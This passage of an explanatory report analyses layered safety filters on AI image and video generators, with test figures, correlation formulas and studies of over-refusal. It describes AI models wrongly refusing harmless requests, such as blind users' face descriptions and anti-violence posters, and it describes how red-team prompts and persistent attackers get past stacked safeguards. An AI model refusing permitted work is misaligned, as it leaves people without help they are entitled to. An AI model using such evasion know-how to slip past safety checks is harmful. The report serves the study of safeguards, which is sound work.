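OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 avoided these compromises because it completed each video before showing it, so a slow check could examine the whole video. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes safeguards that built on those of the first Sora and the company's image generators. Text and image classifiers could block a request before generation. After generation, classifiers for child abuse material and a safety reasoning model could block the finished video.

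At launch, OpenAI also didn't accept uploads of videos or of pictures showing realistic people, and it blocked videos of real people unless those people had agreed through a feature called cameo. It set stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18, for videos based on an upload that might show a minor, and for the public feed.

To test the output checks, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts from its red teamers through a version of Sora 2 trained to be helpful without refusing. This produced unsafe videos for the filters to catch:

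| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Permissible videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The checks missed only 0.3% of the self-harm videos but blocked 5.4% of the permissible ones in that category, the highest rate of wrongful blocks. OpenAI seems to have deliberately set a low threshold for blocking in this category. A lower threshold can't explain why the checks did better on sexual content with a likeness than on sexual content without one, because they both missed fewer videos and wrongly blocked fewer. OpenAI didn't give the number of videos in each category, so small differences are hard to judge.

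Sora 2 is no longer available. OpenAI closed the app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. A later newsletter, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, reported that OpenAI planned to bring it back.

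## How much protection the layers add together

Adding layers reduces misses but increases false alarms, because a forbidden picture reaches the user only if every layer misses it, while any single layer can mistakenly block a harmless request. The reduction in misses depends largely on whether the layers miss the same material.

### The arithmetic when any layer can block

Suppose two checks examine the same item and either can block it. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of violations they miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of permissible items they flag. If they make their mistakes independently,

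violations missed by both = m₁ × m₂

permissible items flagged by at least one = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

With invented rates of 10% for misses and 2% for false alarms, a stack of equally good layers would perform like this:

| Layers | Violations that escape | Permissible items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

How much protection the layers add together depends on how often they fail at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme example of ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail on the same occasions, the chance of failure is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

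Real stacks fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that covers the whole range:

missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here, ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. If each check misses 10% of items and ρ is 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. That is nearly four times the 1% for independent checks, but the second check still catches 63% of what the first lets through.

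Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false alarms. If two checks flag the same harmless pictures, the second adds no wrongful blocks, but if they never flag the same ones, their false alarm rates add up. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) puts the total rate for any number of classifiers between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. A company that wants to keep wrongful blocks below 2% with four layers can be sure of it only by keeping each layer below 0.5%, which leads to more misses. In one of the paper's experiments, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases and the best pair detected 48, while adding a third classifier detected no more.

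### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same things. The study concerns written actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database, so it offers only indirect evidence about pictures. Yang tested several AI judges and a set of fixed rules on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
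|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge was worth far less than multiplication suggests, while the rules delivered almost exactly what it predicts. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result:

n = ln(J) / ln(g)

J is the share of violations that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The number of independent layers a combination is worth, n, is ln(J) / ln(g). For the two judges in the table, J is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3. Across all the pairs and two ways of counting a miss, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

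Independence alone doesn't make a safeguard useful. The rule layer missed 53% of violations in actions involving cloud computing, which its rules did not cover well. Making a layer more accurate doesn't necessarily add protection either. When Yang added cloud rules, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A developer choosing another layer should therefore test it on violations that the existing layers miss.

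Layers can also interfere with one another, so testing them separately may not predict how well they work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven text safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They set aside the strongest, a guard classifier, and counted the harmful requests that all six others had failed to stop when tested separately. This suggested that 47% would get through the six combined. When they attacked the combined safeguards, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement.

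The full stack of seven also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of these safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions around it, which changes what the model and the later layers receive. A filter that only classifies images shouldn't cause this problem, but a product that rewrites prompts might.

### Why mistakes coincide

Some material is difficult for every check. A weapon in a dark corner of a picture may escape two unrelated classifiers. Yang cites older research showing that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately written programs fail together. In Yang's own data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how the study measured it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model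 removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards.

*SAGE* notes that layers may also fail together because they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. The 2026 paper shows that extra layers can't reduce misses below the share due to a common cause. Suppose a company's rules leave out a new extremist symbol that appears in 2% of violating pictures. If every layer follows those rules, they will all miss that 2%, no matter how many layers the company adds.

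Evidence from general tests suggests that models built on a common base tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company matched more often. One of Meta's vision models and a related text-only model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A company that builds its text filter and its image filter from such a pair may get less variety than it expects.

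Getting the second model from another developer doesn't necessarily prevent the two from making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study, reports a similar result for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training and architecture as possible reasons.

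Two layers can also miss the same harm because both lack the local knowledge to recognise it, in which case checking the prompt and then the picture offers little protection. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for everyday scenes that carry a harmful meaning in a particular region, such as an insulting gesture or a political code. An AI judge with no cultural instructions rated the harm 0.82 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than a judge told to assess the scene as an expert on that region. The two judges agreed closely on prompts whose harm was obvious without local knowledge. Jang and colleagues found the same weakness in deployed moderation systems for both text and images.

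Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to methods of training AI models. They checked seven methods against seven general ways they could fail, and concluded that the methods that are cheapest to add to today's standard training share almost all of their weaknesses. They recommend prioritizing methods that fail differently, even if each is less reliable on its own. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns catastrophic risks, but the same advice would apply to a company choosing its next image filter.

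### Two checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's April 2026 test makes it possible to check for independence in a real image product. The company scored the prompt check and the image check separately on every violating picture, including pictures that the prompt check would normally have prevented. In instant mode, the published totals imply the following counts:

| | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
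|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the misses were independent, the expected number of escapes would be

685 × (87 / 685) × (156 / 685) = 87 × 156 / 685 = 19.8

Both checks missed 27 pictures, about seven more than expected if their misses were independent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 5% to 7% of the time, depending on the version of the statistical test, so this is only weak evidence that the checks tend slightly to miss the same pictures. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107 of 464 violating pictures and the prompt check missed 242. If those misses were independent, both checks would miss about 55.8 pictures (107 × 242 / 464), and they missed 58.

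The correlation between the two checks was about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. By Yang's formula, the two checks together were worth 1.8 independent layers in instant mode and 2.0 in thinking mode, much more than two AI judges reading the same text. This is probably because one check judges the wording of the request and the other judges the finished picture.

The totals combine all categories of harm, though, which could hide some shared failures. If the image check is better at catching gore and the prompt check is better at catching illegal instructions, that difference could cancel out, in the totals, a tendency for both checks to miss the same cases within each category.

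The results also show how much the checks depend on the image model in front of them:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Undetected violations, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

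Thinking mode, which uses safe completions, produced violations in 6.7% of pictures, less than a third of the rate in instant mode. If the checks had missed 3.9% of these violations, as they did in instant mode, undetected violations would have fallen to about 0.26% of all pictures. The actual figure was 0.84%, almost the same as in instant mode.

The two checks were therefore nearly independent of each other, but how often they missed violations depended on the model's behaviour. Thinking mode seems to have prevented mainly the violations that the checks would have caught anyway, so a higher share of those left were hard to catch. Its reasoning and web search may also have produced pictures that were harder to judge. Either way, multiplying the model's improvement by the checks' earlier miss rate would have made the forecast far too optimistic.

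The figures for thinking mode are also less certain than the count of 464 violations might suggest, because OpenAI repeated the same prompts. A few especially difficult prompts may account for several of the escapes.

### What the chat model's refusals added in 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it tested its safety layers with and without refusals by the chat model, keeping the prompt and output filters on both times. One test replayed thousands of conversations from outside red teamers, who had tried to get around the safeguards. Another used synthetic conversations written to probe each policy, and a third used text prompts that reflected real-world use.

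| Test | Refusals by chat model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | Off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Red teamers | On | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated | Off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated | On | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic prompts | On | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the red teamers' conversations, the chat model reduced unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was worse on the automated test, where unsafe results fell only from 3.1% to 2.5% while over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 17.0%. On realistic prompts, both scores changed by just 0.3 percentage points.

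The chat model probably had little left to catch because the filters had already blocked most of the violations. These figures measure only what its refusals add to the existing safeguards. Without the filters, its refusals might prevent far more violations.

Most of the benefit on the red teamers' conversations came from violent, abusive and hateful imagery. In that category, refusals reduced unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% and raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe results fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%. For instructions for illicit activities, neither score changed, but the test included only 25 such examples. Judging violence and abuse often depends on context, which may explain both why a model that can read the conversation helps more there and why it wrongly refuses so often.

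Surprisingly, the system produced unsafe output more often on realistic prompts, at about 7%, than on either set written to provoke it. OpenAI doesn't explain this. It drew the realistic prompts from several safety categories, so they were not a sample of ordinary requests. They may have included more borderline cases, or the red teamers may have concentrated on attacks that the filters handled well.

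### Results for ChatGPT Images 2.5

In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated September 8, 2026, OpenAI reported three possible outcomes for each adversarial prompt: the system could generate a safe picture, block the request or picture, or show an unsafe picture.

| Outcome | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
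| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |

The drop from 1.64% to 1.09% is a reduction of about a third, but it was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and looks only at prompts where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 2,000 prompts, 10 led to unsafe pictures from both systems, 23 from only the old one and 12 from only the new one, for totals of 33 and 22. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would still happen by chance about 9% of the time. The new system may well be safer, but a result like this couldn't establish that.

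OpenAI made 60 comparisons with the older system, across the overall results and nine policy areas, and 12 met its 5% standard for significance. About three would have met it by chance if nothing had changed. In all 12, the new models produced a larger share of safe pictures or triggered a smaller share of blocks. The models therefore seem to have improved, although the test couldn't detect a difference in what finally reached users.

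The results by policy area show where the product depends most on its filters. These are for Sunburst, with the older system's rate of unsafe pictures in the last column:

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0, unsafe shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
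| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Sexual and political prompts both led to an unsafe picture less than 1% of the time, but for different reasons. The model produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts, while the filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual ones. A fault in the filters could therefore let through many more unsafe pictures in the sexual category. Some blocked prompts might have led to safe pictures, so the table may overstate the filters' contribution.

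Requests related to wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe pictures, even though the filters seldom blocked anything. If every block is counted as a violation caught, the filters stopped about 78% of violations in this category, compared with over 99% for sexual content. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary, which makes it harder for an image check to detect.

The smaller categories provide little evidence about progress. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case a single picture would account for the improvement from 2.56% to zero.

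### How much an automated grader can miss

All these rates depend on a grader that decides which outputs are unsafe. OpenAI used ten judgements per picture for Images 2.0, which helps reduce the effect of random mistakes, but if the grader doesn't recognise a hateful symbol, it will probably miss it all ten times.

Even different models may not supply many independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

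n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Ten judgements from the same grader would probably be worth even fewer independent votes.

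A grader's blind spots are especially harmful to a test of layers if the layers share them. A violating picture that both checks and the grader miss is counted as safe, so the calculation leaves it out. In instant mode, the grader judged 2,427 pictures acceptable. If it was wrong about 30 of them, just over 1%, and both checks had missed those 30 too, escapes would rise from 27 of 685 to 57 of 715, or from 3.9% to 8.0%. Independent checks would let only about 30 through, so these checks would no longer look independent.

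OpenAI doesn't name the model it used as a grader, so outsiders can't tell how closely the grader is related to the monitor. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to the judge, because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A grader related to the monitor could overlook the monitor's misses in the same way.

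Human checks can show how far automated graders undercount harmful responses. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one of the researchers labeled 618 text responses without seeing the automated verdicts and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Most of the sample came from cases that were difficult for the main grader, so the gap would be smaller on typical responses. But difficult cases are also the most likely to get past the safety layers, and even a few matter when the reported failure rate is about 1%.

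### Fixed prompts and persistent users

OpenAI cautions that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the configurations it tested. The same product, Images 2.0, showed unsafe pictures for about 0.9% of prompts in the April test and 1.64% in the September test. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards between tests, so comparing the April score for Images 2.0 with the September score for Images 2.5 would not show that the newer product was worse.

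A fixed set of test prompts also becomes less informative if developers keep using it to find and repair weaknesses, because the stack may improve on those prompts while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones. Attackers can adapt to the safeguards too, and a layer that looks nearly perfect in one test may be much weaker in another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the strongest safeguard let through 3% of harmful requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another, although the second attack had a thirtieth of the search budget.

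Most people never ask for anything forbidden, so the share of all pictures that break the rules in ordinary use should be far below 1.09%. Estimating that share would require a sample of real traffic large enough to find rare violations, and reviewers who could recognise them.

The per-prompt rate of 1.09% may understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.9891^100) of getting at least one unsafe picture. Real attempts differ in difficulty, and a user who keeps repeating a hopeless request may never succeed, but a user can also learn from each refusal. The per-prompt rate leaves out both this learning and the account reviews that might stop the user before the hundredth attempt.

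### Evidence from other developers

OpenAI's image system cards are unusually useful because they report what the model produced separately from what each check caught. It is unclear whether other large developers publish comparable breakdowns. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives safety results as changes from the previous model, so readers can't tell how much each layer contributed. Runway has described the three stages of its live-video moderation without giving a catch rate for each.

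Outside researchers can recover part of the missing information when a company offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests the same 5,940 inputs on commercial image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and on a local copy of the open model behind Alibaba's service. The difference in results between Alibaba's hosted and local versions is an estimate of what the safeguards around the model contribute.

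That comparison can't separate the effect of a prompt filter from that of an output filter, because both are part of the hosted service. Alibaba's service also returned some unexplained errors, which the researchers count as blocks, although an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard caused them. A total refusal rate is even less informative. Zhang, Guan and colleagues traced refusals to their source and found that the total can be high even when the guard blocks nothing, because the model itself refuses so often. To measure each layer's contribution, an evaluator needs that layer's decision on every item, including items that another layer has already blocked, and usually only the developer has those records.

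## Wrongful refusals and who bears them

A wrongful refusal can start in the model, in a classifier or in the company's rules. Suppose a nurse uploads a photo of a wound and asks how to dress it. The model may refuse because its training linked blood with violence. A classifier may block the photo because the company set a low threshold to catch nearly all gore. Or the system may have worked as designed because the company banned all pictures of injuries.

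The nurse gets no help in any of these cases. A company that tests for over-refusal only against its own rules, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's image generation, will miss a ban that is too broad. Outside researchers usually decide for themselves which requests are harmless, so their tests can also count refusals that a company's rules require.

### Harmless pictures that trigger refusals

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) tests 20 models on 300 harmless questions about pictures. A third of the pictures contain something alarming but irrelevant, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. Another third show harm in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. The rest come with a question that has both a sensible and an absurd reading. For example, a user shares a photo of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

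People read the answers and counted the refusals. Some companies' models behaved very differently in the consumer product and in the API, the interface for developers:

| | API | Web product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro / Gemini Advanced | 34.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.0% |

On the web, Claude refused 95 of the 100 questions about pictures that oppose harm. Li and colleagues suspect that extra filters and stricter policies for the general public caused these refusals, though they couldn't inspect either product. GPT-4o refused less on the web, so consumer products don't always refuse more.

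Some of these refusals are defensible. For 9% of the questions, most of the five reviewers thought an AI couldn't answer without providing harmful content. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) notes that some of the examples are borderline. But disputed cases can't explain refusal rates above 60%.

Li and colleagues then examined 30 questions that had triggered refusals to find which step went wrong in Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. About 35% of the models' picture descriptions contained errors, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one. An accurate description often fixed the refusals caused by irrelevant dangers. In the other two groups, the models mostly kept refusing even after the researchers explained both the picture and the user's intention. Better vision would therefore help in the dinosaur case, but the poster and parrot cases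 seem to need better judgement.

### Describing a picture that contains harmful words

A user may also have a good reason to ask about a picture that does contain something harmful, such as wanting help understanding a friend's post about suicide. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 models 1,200 pictures of harmful written requests, such as a question about making a bomb, and asked only for a description. It repeated the test with harmless versions of the same sentences.

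GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful set and 0.6% of the harmless one, so the words in the pictures caused the refusals. In at least one case, the model tried to follow the text in the picture instead of the user's request. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful set.

Ren and colleagues don't count GPT-5's result as a success because they wanted a safe completion, which would describe the picture, warn about the text and avoid repeating its harmful parts. GPT-5 did this 2.2% of the time, and GPT-5-Nano, the best model, did it 12.9% of the time. That standard seems too cautious to me for a question that contains no instructions, and a blind user or a content moderator may need the exact words.

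The study's refusal and safe-completion categories overlap, since its human baseline scored 100% on both. GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% refusal rate may therefore consist largely of safe completions, which the researchers wanted. The overlap can't explain GPT-4.1's 70.4% refusal rate, because that model had almost no safe completions.

When the text in the pictures was in Chinese, GPT-5-Nano's share of direct answers fell from 86% to 62%. Speakers of languages other than English may face more refusals for the same request. GPT-4o's voice detector similarly cut off too many non-English conversations.

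Automatic counting can inflate refusal rates by mistaking helpful answers for refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a detector that searches answers for set phrases, including "self-care" and "harm reduction". Because these phrases can also appear in helpful answers, the paper treats its over-refusal rates as upper limits.

### What safety training teaches by accident

A model learns to refuse from examples, and it may learn to rely on a detail unrelated to safety. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found such a detail in VLGuard, a publicly available safety dataset. Questions beginning with "Share" appeared only among the unsafe examples, and more than half of the answers to them were refusals. A model can therefore reduce its training errors by refusing questions that begin with that word, without understanding the request.

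The researchers reworded harmless questions so that they began with "Share" and gave them to versions of LLaVA 1.5:

| | Original wording refused | "Share" wording refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| After training on VLGuard | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| After unlearning | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The 4.5% figure would have looked reassuring in an ordinary test. When the researchers hid the word "Share" from the trained model, its tendency to refuse fell, which supports their explanation.

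Unlearning, in the last row, is meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model without training it on example refusals. It largely avoided the false cue, though scores on most tests of general ability fell by about one or two percentage points. But the unlearned model answered 94% of unsafe requests with irrelevant text. A user whose harmless request resembled an unsafe one might get the same kind of answer, which could be more confusing than a refusal.

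Harmless examples in the training data offer another remedy. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports newer MOSSBench results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model:

| | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| No safety instruction or extra training | 15.3% |
| General safety instruction | 27.7% |
| Safety training with harmless examples | 24.7% |
| Safety training without them | 91.3% |

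The training included only 120 examples of refusals, balanced by 1,400 harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, the model refused almost everything. With them, training raised refusals of harmful versions of the MOSSBench questions from 73.8% to 85.2%. This made the model safer, but it now also refuses about one in ten of the harmless questions it used to answer.

Reasoning before answering seems to help as well. In their experiments with blank images, Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested five models on text alone, with reasoning switched off and on. The harmless requests in the test were ones that sound risky:

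| | Harmless refused, off | Harmless refused, on | Harmful refused, off | Harmful refused, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% | 57.6% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% | 40.9% | 98.6% | 92.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 43.6% | 22.9% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% | 3.5% | 95.4% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9% | 12.9% | 79.8% | 77.1% |

With reasoning on, every model refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. The models also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better, as measured by d′, so they hadn't merely become more permissive. InternVL's refusals of harmful requests fell the most, by nearly 19 points.

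### Cautious filters on image generators

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five image-generation systems on 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones in nine categories. The harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a picture that at least two of three AI judges considered harmless.

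| | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness trade off against each other, and this holds across the table as a whole. But DALL·E 3 through the API did better than both Imagen and FLUX on both measures, so a company with a poor filter can improve safety or usefulness without giving up the other.

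The researchers ran FLUX at its lowest safety tolerance, a cautious setting, and it relied on a check of the finished picture. It refused 86.5% of harmless prompts in the violence category but only 3% of those about copyright, where a picture check has less to detect. Companies often choose such caution deliberately, as OpenAI did with the classifier that misclassified about one in five adults as children.

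The two DALL·E 3 results come from the same image model in different products. Cheng and colleagues suspect the results differ because ChatGPT uses stricter filter settings. The chat model's own refusals probably contributed too, given how much such refusals raised over-refusal in OpenAI's later test of GPT-4o.

ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, it rejected a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted a realistic scene of people doing the same thing. These refusals seem to depend more on wording than on harm.

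Rewriting the prompts cut the refusal rate from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A user whose rewritten prompt is accepted may still not get the picture they wanted.

These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. By contrast, *AtelierEval* (2026) tests how well people and language models write image prompts, and only five of its 7,200 prompts were refused, all by one generator. Human experts judged all five safe.

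A rate of five in 7,200 would come to about 2.8 million refusals at the volume of 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports. These refusals would fall mostly on people whose work or interests involve sensitive subjects. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Trying again was enough for some of the refused prompts in that study, but for others the researchers had to explain that the content was fictional.

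False alarms can also be deliberate. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made guard models flag images that look harmless to people.

### Be My Eyes and the rule on faces

The clearest case of a broad rule hurting a particular group comes from Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision. In March 2023, it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photos from a user's phone. The trial grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

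Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and the faces of people they met or came across in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester wrote about the value of hearing descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-4V refused to identify people or state sensitive traits such as age or race. The company called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect". Its reasons included privacy law and the risk of biased descriptions. A tool that recognises strangers would also help stalkers.

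As a compromise, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces and other features without naming anyone. A user could learn that a woman in a photo has short grey hair and is smiling, but not that she is a particular politician.

This removed much of the harm to blind users while keeping the protection against identifying strangers. It still didn't let blind users recognise people by their faces, as sighted people can. OpenAI said it hoped to allow identification someday, and left open whether blind people should get special treatment under rules on identification.

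The model's errors were also a reason for caution, apart from strangers' privacy. Testers found that it made basic errors with great confidence, and one said it had described a menu item that didn't exist. A blind user may have no easy way to check a description of a face. Be My Eyes offered to connect users to a human volunteer in such cases, which seems better than withholding the description.

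### How Google came to pause Gemini's pictures of people

Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people so that its images would not reproduce biases in the training data, such as by drawing every doctor as a white man. In February 2024, users found that Gemini varied people's race even when the result was historically inaccurate, for instance by drawing Black and Asian people as German soldiers in 1943.

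Gemini also refused too much. Cheng and colleagues cite a news report that Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in a company blog post that the tuning hadn't accounted for prompts that clearly shouldn't show a range of people, and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended, treating harmless prompts as sensitive. In both cases, Gemini followed a general pattern regardless of what the user had asked for.

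The pause was much broader than the refusals that had led to it, and blocked even requests for a cartoon of a person walking a dog. Li and colleagues suggest that a filter on pictures of people may also have contributed to Gemini Advanced's 63.7% refusal rate on MOSSBench, where 178 of the 300 pictures contain people. That link is uncertain because Google's announcement was about generating pictures of people, while MOSSBench consists of questions about existing pictures.

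In August 2024, six months after banning all generated pictures of people, Google began allowing them again with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. It still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children and very violent or sexual scenes.

### OpenAI's case for narrower rules

OpenAI made a similar change in March 2025, when it launched GPT-4o's image generation. ChatGPT had previously rejected requests for public figures, hateful symbols and racial features, according to *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation*. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company would replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

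A company that bans pictures of public figures has to decide who counts as one, and Jang didn't think employees of an AI lab should judge who is "important enough". OpenAI instead allowed such pictures by default, so a cartoonist could depict a president without the company's approval. It also created a list for people who didn't want its models to depict them.

She also argued that companies weigh the effects of a ban unfairly, because the harm from a bad picture is easy to imagine but nobody sees the jokes, lessons and designs that the ban prevents. A refusal can also be insulting. ChatGPT had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive. OpenAI did keep stricter protections for users under 18.

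Jang was defending her own company's product, and The Decoder pointed out that looser rules at competitors such as xAI may have pressured OpenAI. Her argument about unseen losses is still good, and the tests of over-refusal give it some support.

The case for caution rests largely on who is harmed by a mistake. If ChatGPT wrongly refuses to draw a cartoon, the user loses a picture they may be able to get elsewhere. A convincing fake that it should have refused to make harms the person depicted, and deleting the original won't remove the copies. BGR, a technology news site, criticised OpenAI for making deepfakes so easy to create, and recalled Scarlett Johansson's objection to a fake video attacking Kanye West.

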